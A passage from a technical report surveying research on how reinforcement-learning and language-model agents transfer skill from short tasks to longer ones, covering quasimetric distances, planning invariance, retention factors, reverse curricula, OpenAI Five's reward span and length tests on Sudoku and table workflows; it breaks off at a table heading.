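But the number of planning decisions still grows with the project. Dividing the month takes 25 plans: one for the month, four for the weeks and 20 for the days. If each plan has a 99% chance of being sound and the agent can't repair a bad one, the chance that all 25 are sound is 78%. A four-month project takes 101 plans, and the chance that all of them are sound falls to 36%. The agent would therefore have to plan more reliably as projects got longer.

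Month-long plans are also harder to test. An agent that chooses a poor subgoal in a one-hour task finds out within minutes. In a month-long project, an agent that builds the payment system on a database that can't handle refunds may not find out until the third week, when most of the other modules depend on that choice. An experienced engineer would try a refund on the first day, before writing anything that relied on the database. This subgoal produces nothing the customer asked for and only checks whether the rest of the plan will work. An agent trained on hour-long tasks has little reason to learn this habit, because it can usually build the whole thing and see whether it works.

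## From near goals to distant goals in deep reinforcement learning

A month-long project differs from an hour-long one in so many ways that it is hard to tell what an agent has carried over. In a simulated maze, two tasks can differ only in the distance to the goal, which researchers can measure exactly. This makes mazes a good place to study zero-shot length transfer in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from trial and error. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) call this transfer horizon generalization. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that it is possible under certain conditions and measure how much of it existing methods achieve.

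### Goals, distances and waypoints

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action based on its current state and a goal state it has to reach. In a maze, a state is the agent's position. For a robot that moves objects, the state also includes where the objects are. A single trained agent handles every goal, so researchers don't have to design a separate reward for each.

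Many of these agents learn to estimate the distance from any state to any goal, roughly in steps, and take the action that leaves the least distance to go. The distance may depend on the direction of travel. In a town with one-way streets, driving from the bakery to the station might take 5 minutes and driving back 9. But the quickest route from the bakery to the hospital can never take longer than the quickest route that passes the station. This rule is the triangle inequality. For a start s, a waypoint w and a goal g, it is

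d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back. The distance is zero from a state to itself and positive between different states.

Shortest routes always satisfy these conditions, and *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents a learning method designed around this fact. An ordinary neural network's estimates may not satisfy them. Suppose a network has learned from separate journeys that it takes 5 minutes to get from the bakery to the station and 6 minutes from the station to the hospital. If its training included no journey from the bakery to the hospital, it may estimate 30 minutes for that trip. A quasimetric network's estimates always satisfy the triangle inequality, so its estimates for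 short journeys put an upper limit on its estimates for the longer journeys they make up. In this example, its estimate can't exceed 11 minutes.

An agent has planning invariance if it acts the same way whether its goal is the final destination or a waypoint on the way there. A driver with this property sets off down the same street for the hospital as for the station, provided the station is on the way. In symbols,

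π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

where π(a | s, g) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its goal is g, and w lies on a shortest route. Dividing the journey into parts gives such an agent no advantage, because it already acts as if it had done so. Myers and colleagues prove that an agent that minimises a quasimetric distance can always have this property, as long as it chooses consistently between equally good actions.

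### From distance c to distance 2c

Suppose an agent has planning invariance and takes a shortest route to every goal less than c steps away. If its goal is slightly less than 2c steps away, the midpoint of a shortest route to that goal is less than c steps away. Because the midpoint is on a shortest route, the best first step towards it is also a best first step towards the goal. Planning invariance makes the agent take that step, and the same reasoning applies from its next position.

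The agent is therefore optimal up to distance 2c. Repeating the argument from 2c extends this to 4c, then 8c, and after ten rounds in all to 1,024c. The agent needs no training at any of these longer distances. Myers and colleagues also prove a version of this result for worlds in which actions have random effects.

Without planning invariance, an agent that performs perfectly on short journeys may still fail on longer ones. To prove this, the researchers take an agent that is optimal for all goals up to H steps away and make it choose a wrong action for a single goal H + 1 steps away. The agent is still perfect at every distance it trained on.

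The proof also assumes that the agent succeeds at every nearby goal from every starting state. If the agent never learned to get through a doorway, it will fail on every long route that needs that doorway. A long route may connect a start and a goal that the agent has never seen together, but the agent must have seen every state on the route.

A random agent shows why this assumption matters. It ignores its goal, so it acts the same way for a waypoint as for the destination, which means it has perfect planning invariance. But it rarely reaches even nearby goals, so it has no short-distance success to extend to distant goals.

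### The retention factor

Real agents succeed less often each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this with a retention factor, η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps at twice the distance. If η is the same for every doubling, an agent that starts at 100% has a success rate of ηⁿ after n doublings. At η = 0.8, the rate falls from 100% to 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% over four doublings. It halves after about 3.1 doublings, at about 8.6 times the original distance.

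The researchers also define an agent's reach, which is the area under its curve of success against distance, in units of the original distance. In the worst case, success drops at the very beginning of each doubling, and the reach is

Reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η)

for η below 1/2. From 1/2 upward, the reach is infinite, because each doubling covers twice as many distances as the one before while success at most halves.

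An agent with infinite reach can still succeed very rarely at any one long distance. If η is 1/2, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at 1,024 times the original distance. The last column of this table is closer to the time horizon, and it assumes that success declines smoothly between doublings.

| Retention factor η | Reach | Distance at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 1.2 times the original |
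| 0.4 | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 2 times |
| 0.8 | Infinite | 8.6 times |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 96 times |
| 0.95 | Infinite | 11,700 times |

If η stays at 0.8 while developers train agents at ever longer distances, the 50% length is always 8.6 times the distance the agent has mastered, which is a large but one-time gain. Suppose instead that η rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in one year and to 0.95 in the next, so that the loss at each doubling halves every year. The 50% length then grows elevenfold in the first year and more than a hundredfold in the second, which is superexponential growth.

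This result requires retention, η, to be the same at every distance. Retention isn't constant under the p^H formula, which assumes that an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate. Doubling the task length then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at one length succeeds 81% of the time at twice that length, and 66%, 43% and 19% of the time after further doublings. Its retention falls from 0.90 to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, and halving its error rate only doubles the length at which it succeeds half the time. Whether skills learned on short tasks could make horizons accelerate in this way therefore depends on how retention changes with distance.

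### Mazes, ants and humanoids

In the simplest experiment, Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps in a small maze. Only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal appeared in the same walk. They estimated distances from the average travel times in these walks. They then made a second set of estimates by shortening any distance longer than a route through some waypoint, and repeating this until nothing changed.

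An agent that followed the corrected distances succeeded nearly as often on distant goals as on near ones, and giving it waypoints didn't help. The researchers say this makes sense because the correction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. The experiment still shows the theorem working when most journeys are new.

The researchers then replaced the table of distances with small neural networks. The quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used the straight-line distance between their internal representations of the start and goal had an η of about 0.5, and a standard network with no built-in measure of distance did worse. Except for the random agent, methods that transferred better to distant goals gained less from waypoints, as we would expect from the theorem.

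The next agent was a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that has to coordinate eight joints to walk. The researchers trained it on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on goals up to 30 metres away. Both the learning method and the type of network affected its performance on distant goals, and all five combinations they tried lost some success as the goals got farther away.

They also compared the quasimetric network with a standard one on two harder problems. In one, the ant walked through a winding maze, and in the other, a simulated humanoid walked towards a goal. Training again used goals within 10 metres. The table gives the success rate at the longer distance divided by the rate at the shorter one.

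| Distances compared | Ant maze, quasimetric | Ant maze, standard | Humanoid, quasimetric | Humanoid, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The values of 1.00 are not evidence of transfer, because the agents had trained at both 5 and 10 metres. The ratios also don't give the success rates, so 0.93 could mean a fall from 90% to 84% or from 10% to 9%.

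The network's structure mattered greatly in the maze. When the goal distance rose from 15 to 30 metres, the quasimetric agent kept 93% of its success, while the standard agent, trained on goals at the same distances, kept only 10%. The difference was much smaller for the humanoid. When the distance rose from 25 to 50 metres, even the quasimetric agents lost about three quarters of their success.

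This decline is steeper than random errors would produce. If the quasimetric agent in the maze had failed at a constant rate per metre, a ratio of 0.93 between 15 and 30 metres would imply about 0.89 between 25 and 50 metres, but the measured ratio was 0.25.

One likely reason is that errors in large distance estimates hide the small differences between actions. If a goal is 10 steps away, a good action leaves 9 steps and a bad one leaves 11. A 5% error in the estimates is about half a step, so the agent can still tell the two apart. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, the same actions leave 999 and 1,001 steps, and a 5% error is about 50 steps. The triangle inequality rules out some of these errors, but it doesn't make the estimates exact.

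Growth would accelerate in the way described above only if retention held steady or rose with distance, and here it fell. However, the agents trained only on goals within 10 metres, so this result does not quite test the argument about doublings. A closer test would be to train other agents on goals up to 20 and 40 metres away and check whether they kept more of their success at twice their own training distance.

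### Joining pieces of separate trajectories

Some learning methods can reach distant goals without a quasimetric network by joining pieces of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run. If one trajectory goes from the bakery to the station and another from the station to the hospital, an agent that can stitch them together can drive from the bakery to the hospital, even though no trajectory contains the whole journey.

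The usual way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for each state from the estimate for the next one. Once the agent has learned how far the hospital is from the station, it can use that distance to update its estimates for the places before the station on the other trajectory. Monte Carlo methods learn only from what followed in the same trajectory, so they can't directly pass information from one trajectory to another.

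Supervised methods have a similar problem. They treat a later state in a trajectory as the goal and imitate the actions that led to it. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) showed that larger datasets don't necessarily help, because a given start and goal may never appear in the same trajectory, however many are collected. The paper's method changes some of the goals. If a trajectory ends at the station, for example, the method finds another that passes near the station and picks a later point on it, such as the hospital, as the new goal. The agent then learns that the way to the station is also the start of the way to the hospital. This improved results by up to 2.5 times in tests on ten environments.

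*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) found that stitching can fail when a task has several parts. Agents moved boxes around a grid divided into four quarters. In training, they moved boxes only between neighbouring quarters, but in the test they had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. A temporal-difference method was nearly perfect with one box, but it did worse with more boxes and never succeeded with four.

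With several boxes, an agent could carry one to the opposite quarter while the rest were still at the start. This arrangement had never appeared in training, although every move leading to it had. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to new pairs of states seen in training.

In another test, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Every state in this test could also occur in training, and most of the Monte Carlo methods did well too. Larger networks reduced the remaining loss, and network size mattered more than the choice between temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning.

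A quasimetric network, which allows the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A, did worse than an ordinary distance in these grids. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think this is because every journey there is equally long in both directions, so allowing for direction adds needless complexity. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) similarly warns that quasimetric methods rely on strong assumptions and can be sensitive when these do not fit the problem.

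*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct follow-up to the horizon generalization study and shares two authors with it. Its method, MQE, combines a quasimetric network with updates that look many steps ahead. MQE picks a waypoint later in the same trajectory, then adds the number of steps to the waypoint and the estimated distance from the waypoint to the goal. This passes information along a trajectory much faster than updating one step at a time. With only single-step updates, the agent never succeeded on a humanoid maze.

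They tested MQE mainly on *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark where agents learn only from recorded trajectories. In their ant-maze tests, the trajectories covered only four metres. They also built a "colossal" maze, which can take 4,000 steps to cross. CMD is a slightly different version of the quasimetric method that Myers, Ji and Eysenbach had tested.

| Maze, after training on short pieces | MQE | CMD | Best of seven earlier methods |
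|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant | 35.1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Ant, colossal | 27.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid, giant | 26.5% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

CMD almost always failed, so a quasimetric network was clearly not enough by itself here. With MQE, a good deal of skill carried over to journeys many times longer than any in the training data. MQE still did better when trained on longer trajectories, succeeding 48.6% of the time in the colossal ant maze and 46.5% in the giant humanoid maze. Its success rate when trained on short pieces of trajectories was about 57% as high.

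Zheng and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single tasks, such as putting one object on a plate. They showed it an image of several objects in place and let it work without further guidance. MQE succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. The best result by any rival method was 10 with one object, 6 with two, 1 with three and none with four.

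The arm kept 83% of its success rate when the number of objects doubled from one to two, but only 20% when it doubled from two to four. If it had placed each object with the same 80% chance, it would have succeeded in about six of the 15 four-object trials. These figures are rough because each task had only 15 trials, but they match the pattern in the simulated robots, whose retention fell as the goal got farther away.

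### What a language agent lacks

The theorem applies when the goal is a particular state, but software projects rarely have such a goal. A customer who asks for an easy-to-use payment system would accept many different programs, and the agent isn't given a finished version to compare with its current work. Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents and goals described in words to future work.

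A language model also has no built-in measure of its distance to the goal. Developers could train it to estimate how much work remains, but nothing in an ordinary model would force its estimates for the parts of a project to agree with its estimate for the whole. It might estimate a week for each half of a project and two months for the whole. Even consistent estimates could be wrong, since a quasimetric only has to obey the triangle inequality.

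Some language agents lack planning invariance. GPT-4 Turbo did much better at the simulated tyre change in the HiAgent experiments when it named subgoals first, which would not have helped a planning-invariant agent. Newer models may gain less from naming subgoals, and researchers could check by comparing their success with and without subgoals on tasks of several lengths.

The assumption about nearby goals is probably the hardest to meet. An agent may be excellent at hour-long repairs in programs it has just opened, but an hour-long repair three weeks into a project starts from half-finished modules and decisions whose reasons are no longer in the agent's context. Hour-long training tasks rarely start from such states, so success on them doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The agent also sees only part of its state at any time, whereas an agent in a small maze can know its exact position.

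Developers could come closer to meeting this condition by starting short tasks in the middle of long projects. For example, they could take snapshots of a large program from hundreds of points in its history and ask the agent to do the next hour's work from each. Each task would be short enough to score quickly, and together they would cover many of the states a long project passes through. They wouldn't cover the states an agent creates through its own mistakes unless developers also took some starting points from the agent's own long runs.

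## Length curricula in deep reinforcement learning

A length curriculum trains an agent on short tasks before longer ones. One well-established way to do this in reinforcement learning is to start the agent partway through a long task. Researchers do this mainly because an agent that always starts at the beginning may never reach the goal, which leaves it with no reward to learn from.

### Why distant rewards are hard to find

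Suppose an agent has b choices at each step, and only one sequence of H actions earns a reward. An agent that acts at random finds that sequence with probability

b^(−H)

An agent that chooses at random among four options per step, only one of them correct, succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts at a five-step task and once in about 1.1 trillion attempts at a 20-step task. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success takes about a second on the short task and about 35 years on the long one. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, so until then training has nothing to reinforce.

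A length curriculum greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the agent starts one step from the goal, it needs about four attempts to find the right action. When it next starts two steps away, it already knows the last action and needs about four more attempts to find the one before it. Working back through all 20 steps takes about 80 attempts. Real agents need many more, because they rarely learn an action from a single success and sometimes forget what they have learned.

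A language model starts with much better guesses than a random agent, but it has the same problem on longer tasks. If it picks the right action 90% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes 12% of 20-step tasks but only about one in 1.4 billion 200-step tasks.

### Starting next to the goal

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a ring over a peg and to insert and turn a key in a lock. The arm received a reward only when it completed the task. Rewarding it for moving the ring closer to the bottom of the peg could have taught it to put the ring down beside the peg and never lift it over the top.

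Training began at the goal, with the ring already on the peg. From there the arm made short sequences of random movements, and the positions it passed through became new starting points. After each round, the researchers kept the starting points from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, because it had little left to learn from easier ones and rarely earned a reward from harder ones. Random movements from the remaining points then produced more starting points, generally a little farther from the goal. Each round also included some old starting points so that the arm would not forget how to finish.

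When the arm instead trained on starting points from the whole area, it succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Nearly all of these successes began with the ring already on the peg or the key almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from many distant positions. A version that moved the starting points outwards without selecting them by success rate also helped, but the arm learned more slowly.

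The method needs a simulator that can place the agent in any state, and random actions must be able to lead from the goal back to the intended starting points. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) points out that random movements are likely to miss states that seldom occur by chance. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that a biased set of starting points can make the agent overfit or slow its progress away from the goal. Random backward steps would work particularly badly for software, because random edits to a finished payment system would break it rather than return it to a half-built state.

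### Working backwards along a demonstration

A recording of one successful attempt provides the earlier states directly. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used such a recording for an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder.

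The researchers recorded about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent began practising near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. Its reward was the game score, so it could improve on the recording instead of copying it. It scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the best earlier method in the researchers' comparison.

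An earlier method had also started games from recorded states, but without gradually moving the starting point back. Salimans and Chen found that the agent did not benefit from the demonstration without this gradual movement. On difficult games, the pace also had to depend on the agent's success, and a fixed schedule did not work well.

The agent had learned only one route through the game. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) addresses this narrowness by adding a second stage. After the agent has worked backward along a few demonstrations, it trains from a wider range of starting states.

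### Extending the reward span in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In a game of about 45 minutes, the system made about 20,000 decisions for each of its five characters. Its developers kept the length of the game the same and changed how far ahead the system looked for rewards.

In reinforcement learning, a reward t steps in the future usually counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting span as

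reward span = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions, here 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.998 gives a span of about a minute, and 0.9997 gives more than seven minutes.

With a short span, an agent can learn to win a fight, because the result follows within seconds. It needs a longer span to learn to give up gold now for control of the map later. But a longer span makes credit assignment harder, because thousands of other actions also affect the rewards that follow any given action.

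The developers of OpenAI Five raised the span from 60 seconds to 840 during ten months of training, and the system beat the world champions in April 2019. To test the effect of the span, they took an agent trained at 180 seconds and continued its training at several others. Longer spans gave it a higher win rate against its earlier self, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the span grew. No agent in this test trained with a long span from the start, so the test can't show whether starting with a short one was necessary.

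Berner and colleagues concluded from a second training run that extending the span from 360 to 840 seconds was ultimately not important. They trained a new agent, Rerun, on the final version of the game and raised its span only from 180 seconds to 360. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, with about a fifth of the training compute.

Frequent rewards also made the long games easier to learn. The agents earned rewards for gold, kills and other signs of progress as well as for winning. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI (2018) rewarded only the final result. That agent still reached semi-professional level, but it learned about ten times more slowly and did not become as good as the best agent with frequent rewards.

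### Errors copied backwards over many steps

Long tasks can remain hard to learn even when the agent doesn't have to find the solution by chance. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data instead of its own attempts. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. In the hardest task, a robot arm had to move eight cubes to given positions.

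Four standard methods failed completely on the eight-cube task, even with a billion steps of data. The same methods generally improved with more data on tasks with only two cubes, so the data collection method was probably not the problem. Making the networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the eight-cube one.

Park and colleagues attribute part of the failure to temporal-difference learning, because it copies errors from one estimate to another. Suppose an agent estimates that a state nine steps from the goal is 9.1 steps away. It adds one step to get a target of 10.1 for the state before it, which copies the error of 0.1, and it may then add another error. If each copy adds 0.05 steps of error in the same direction, the estimate for a goal 1,000 steps away is off by 50. In practice the errors vary from state to state, so they can hide which action is better.

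When an agent copies across more steps at once, fewer errors can add up. An agent that counts 64 recorded steps before it uses its next estimate needs about 16 copies to cover 1,000 steps. If each copy adds an error of 0.05 steps, the total error is 0.8 steps.

The researchers tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. In each position, one action moved the agent forward and the other sent it back to the start. The data covered both actions in every position, so the agent did not need to explore. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster for an agent that copied estimates one step at a time than for one that copied them across 64 steps. Both agents matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the single-step agent's estimates were much farther from the true distances. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal, as expected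 if they accumulated through copying.

On the robot tasks, copying across several steps improved many of the results. But accumulated errors can't explain the whole failure, because one of the four standard methods only imitated the recorded actions and didn't estimate value. On the eight-cube task, agents succeeded only if they chose a nearby subgoal and then the actions to reach it. SHARSA, which combines subgoals with copying across many steps, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all of them.

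The study shows that reducing the effective horizon can help where more data and larger networks do not. It is not evidence of length transfer, because its agents did not practise on two cubes before they trained on eight.

### The cost of each extension

The reverse curricula give agents a head start that can determine whether they learn a task at all. They do not show zero-shot length transfer, because the agents keep training until they start from the full distance. The short tasks are also the final parts of the long one, so the agent can directly reuse what it learns from them. In software work, by contrast, a short task such as a one-hour repair is rarely the final part of the longer project an agent takes on next.

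The argument about doublings depends on how much extra training each extension takes. Salimans and Chen came closest to measuring this, in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. An agent must cross a line of N states, and in each it can step forward or fall off and start again. It gets a reward only at the end, and nothing it learns in one state applies to another. When the agent always started at the beginning, training time grew exponentially with N. With a reverse curriculum, it grew as N², because the agent had N actions to learn and each took on the order of N steps of practice.

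The table shows what these two formulas imply, leaving out constant factors.

| States to cross | Always starting at the beginning, 2^N | Reverse curriculum, N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 400 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 1,600 |
| 80 | About 10²⁴ | 6,400 |

With the curriculum, total training quadruples each time the length doubles, so the extra training for each doubling rises from 300 steps to 1,200 and then 4,800. A constant factor corresponds to a difficulty parameter d of 1 in the AI Futures Model. Without the curriculum, successive doublings would multiply training by about a thousand, a million and a trillion, so d would be 2. The curriculum makes an impossible problem manageable, but superexponential growth requires d below 1.

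The cliff walk rules out the carried-over skills that the argument relies on, so agents that can reuse what they learn should do better. Even then, practice attempts get longer as tasks do. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 attempts each time the task length doubles. Each doubling then takes twice as many training steps as the last, because each attempt is twice as long. If the agent needed 10% fewer attempts each time, each doubling would still take 1.8 times as many steps as the last, and d would still settle at 1. If it needed half as many attempts each time, every doubling would take the same number of steps, and total training would grow by smaller and smaller factors, which would put d below 1.

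None of the larger experiments measured how much practice each increase in length took. Florensa and colleagues tracked the arm's overall success during training. Berner and colleagues measured how much a longer reward span improved play, but not how much training the agent needed to reach the same standard after each extension. For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen report a total of about 50 billion frames over two weeks. They moved the starting point back only when the agent succeeded often enough, so a record of the starting point over time would show how much practice each extra minute of the game took. But some minutes are harder than others, so researchers would need to compare many games to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of particular rooms.

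## Testing language-model agents on longer versions of the same task

Software projects, like the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, differ in difficulty as well as length. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers need longer versions of the same task that require no new skills.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test keeps the rules, the available actions and the reasoning behind each action the same, and changes only the number of steps. For example, a task of adding up 10 two-digit numbers can be fairly lengthened by using 40 numbers, but not by adding a standard deviation calculation, because the extra steps would need new knowledge.

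Researchers also have to measure a task's length by the steps it requires, not the steps an agent takes. In their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. If researchers sorted runs by actions taken, the "long" tasks would include more failures even if length had no effect on success.

The amount of text is harder to hold fixed, because extra steps usually produce extra files and messages. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues kept the rules the same at every length, but it also gave the model the plan, whereas a test of agents has to leave them something to decide at each step.

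### Early tests on strings and short programs

Researchers studied this question in language models before agents were common. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used two simple tasks. In one, the model had to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. A person can solve this at any length by reading from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. In the other task, the model had to follow a short program that set variables to true or false, and give the final value.

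The researchers fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They trained the models on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. For programs, they trained on lengths of 3 to 8 and tested on lengths of up to 19. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths but fell quickly beyond them, and larger models did hardly any better.

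The models had apparently learned a shortcut. In another version of the test, every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s changed. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were always right within that range and no better than guessing outside it. They seem to have counted all the 1s at once and learned which totals from 10 to 20 were odd, which doesn't help with a total such as 23.

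Training the models to write out each step did not solve the problem. On strings longer than those in training, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. Anil and colleagues mainly blamed distractors, the surrounding digits that are irrelevant to the current step. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that results on longer strings also depend heavily on how a model represents each digit's position.

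Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. With a few short worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could often follow the same pattern for 20 steps. The model already had this ability, but fine-tuning on short strings had not brought it out. Perfect scores on short tasks also did not reliably predict transfer to longer ones. Models with the same training data and nearly the same accuracy at the training lengths performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

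### Sudoku and Rush Hour with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how task length affects agents trained by reinforcement learning. They built tasks that had identical decision rules, required the same kind of reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions required. According to the *horizon length* entry in labindex, an online index of AI research, most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on a 4-billion-parameter model.

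One task was Sudoku, where a player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. The number of empty cells determined the task's length. A puzzle with 40 empty cells has the same rules as one with 10, and an agent can solve both by the same process of elimination unless the longer one requires a more advanced technique. The other tasks were Rush Hour, where the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out, and shopping on a simulated website.

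Sudoku also makes it possible to measure step accuracy directly. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses Kim and colleagues' definition, which counts a turn as correct when the agent fills an empty cell with the one right digit.

Longer tasks made training severely unstable, even though they required no new reasoning. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, reports that performance collapsed during training at the third and fourth length levels but not at the first two. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of finding rewards on long tasks and of working out which actions led to them (credit assignment).

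Suppose an agent fills each cell correctly 95% of the time and one wrong digit fails the puzzle. It solves 77% of puzzles with five empty cells, but only 8% of those with 50. An average failed attempt at the longer puzzle contains about 47 correct moves and three wrong ones. If training makes every move in a failed attempt less likely, it mostly penalizes correct moves, so training on long tasks can reduce the step accuracy they require.

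Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the effective horizon in two ways. They let agents use macro actions, such as filling three Sudoku cells in one turn, and they rewarded each subgoal, such as completing one 3 × 3 box, so that a mistake elsewhere didn't cancel the credit for that part. The researchers say in the plain-language summary accompanying *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that these changes made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. WisPaper adds that agents did better when they could choose how many moves to combine than when the number was fixed. A fixed number would force an agent to guess whenever it was sure of only one cell.

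Training with a reduced horizon also improved zero-shot transfer to longer puzzles. In WisPaper's example, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45.

That is an increase of 1.5 to 2.25 times, or about one doubling at most. An agent could achieve this without getting any better at individual moves. By the p^H formula, an agent that solves 80% of puzzles with 30 empty cells would solve 72% of those with 45 if its step accuracy stayed the same. Macro actions could also account for some of the gain. An agent that fills three cells a turn finishes a 45-cell puzzle in 15 turns, while an agent that fills one cell a turn needs 20 turns for a 20-cell puzzle.

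Lengthening tasks during training did not reliably work. Training eventually collapsed when the researchers extended the horizon again, according to labindex. This brief second-hand account is weak evidence against the method in general, since it worked well for robot arms and Atari games. But the account suggests that experience with short tasks doesn't always prevent the problems of training on long ones.

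According to WisPaper, the agents also struggled with solving techniques they had not met in training, such as the X-Wing. In an X-Wing, a digit can go in only two cells in each of two rows, and those cells lie in the same two columns, so a player can rule out that digit elsewhere in those columns. An agent that has learned only simple elimination will get stuck at a step that needs an X-Wing, however accurate it is at the other steps.

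Kokotajlo's argument depends on how often longer tasks need such new techniques. Kim and colleagues' results can't show this, because they removed new techniques from their main comparison to study length alone.

### Table workflows of 4, 8 and 16 actions

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer in a different kind of task. The agent had to apply a chain of operations to a table of data, such as sorting the rows or removing some columns. Each operation produced a new table, which the next operation used.

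At every step, the agent saw all the tables so far and two recipes. One described the correct next operation, and the other came from elsewhere in the same workflow. The agent had to choose a recipe and write the tool call for it, and ordinary software then did the calculation. The software rejected invalid calls and left the tables unchanged. The agent could make up to twice as many calls as the workflow required.

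The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-1.7B on 800 correct actions from four-action workflows. They then tested it on longer workflows and compared it with copies trained at those lengths.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on workflows | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Trained on 4-action workflows | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
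| Trained at the length tested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The model could learn 16-action workflows, but practice on four-action workflows didn't teach it to do them. After that practice, its success rate on eight-action workflows was a quarter of its rate on four-action ones, and it completed no 16-action workflows.

Nie and colleagues then changed only what this model saw. They showed it the contents of the tables needed for the next operation and only the names of the others. Without further training, the model that had learned from four-action workflows completed 20 of 20 eight-action workflows and 18 of 20 sixteen-action ones. On a new set of 20 sixteen-action workflows, it completed 18 with this compact view and none with the full view.

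So the model must have been able to choose operations and write valid calls, but it failed to do so once many tables had accumulated. Earlier mistakes can't fully explain this, because the problem remained in a separate test where the researchers restored the correct tables before each choice. After the first four actions of a 16-action workflow, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time in the full view, about the same as guessing between the two recipes, and 98.3% of the time in the compact view.

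Another test used a view that always displayed the contents of the two newest tables. As before, the researchers restored the correct tables before each choice and used the model that had trained on four actions.

| Position in a 16-action workflow | Correct with all tables shown | Correct with the two newest shown |
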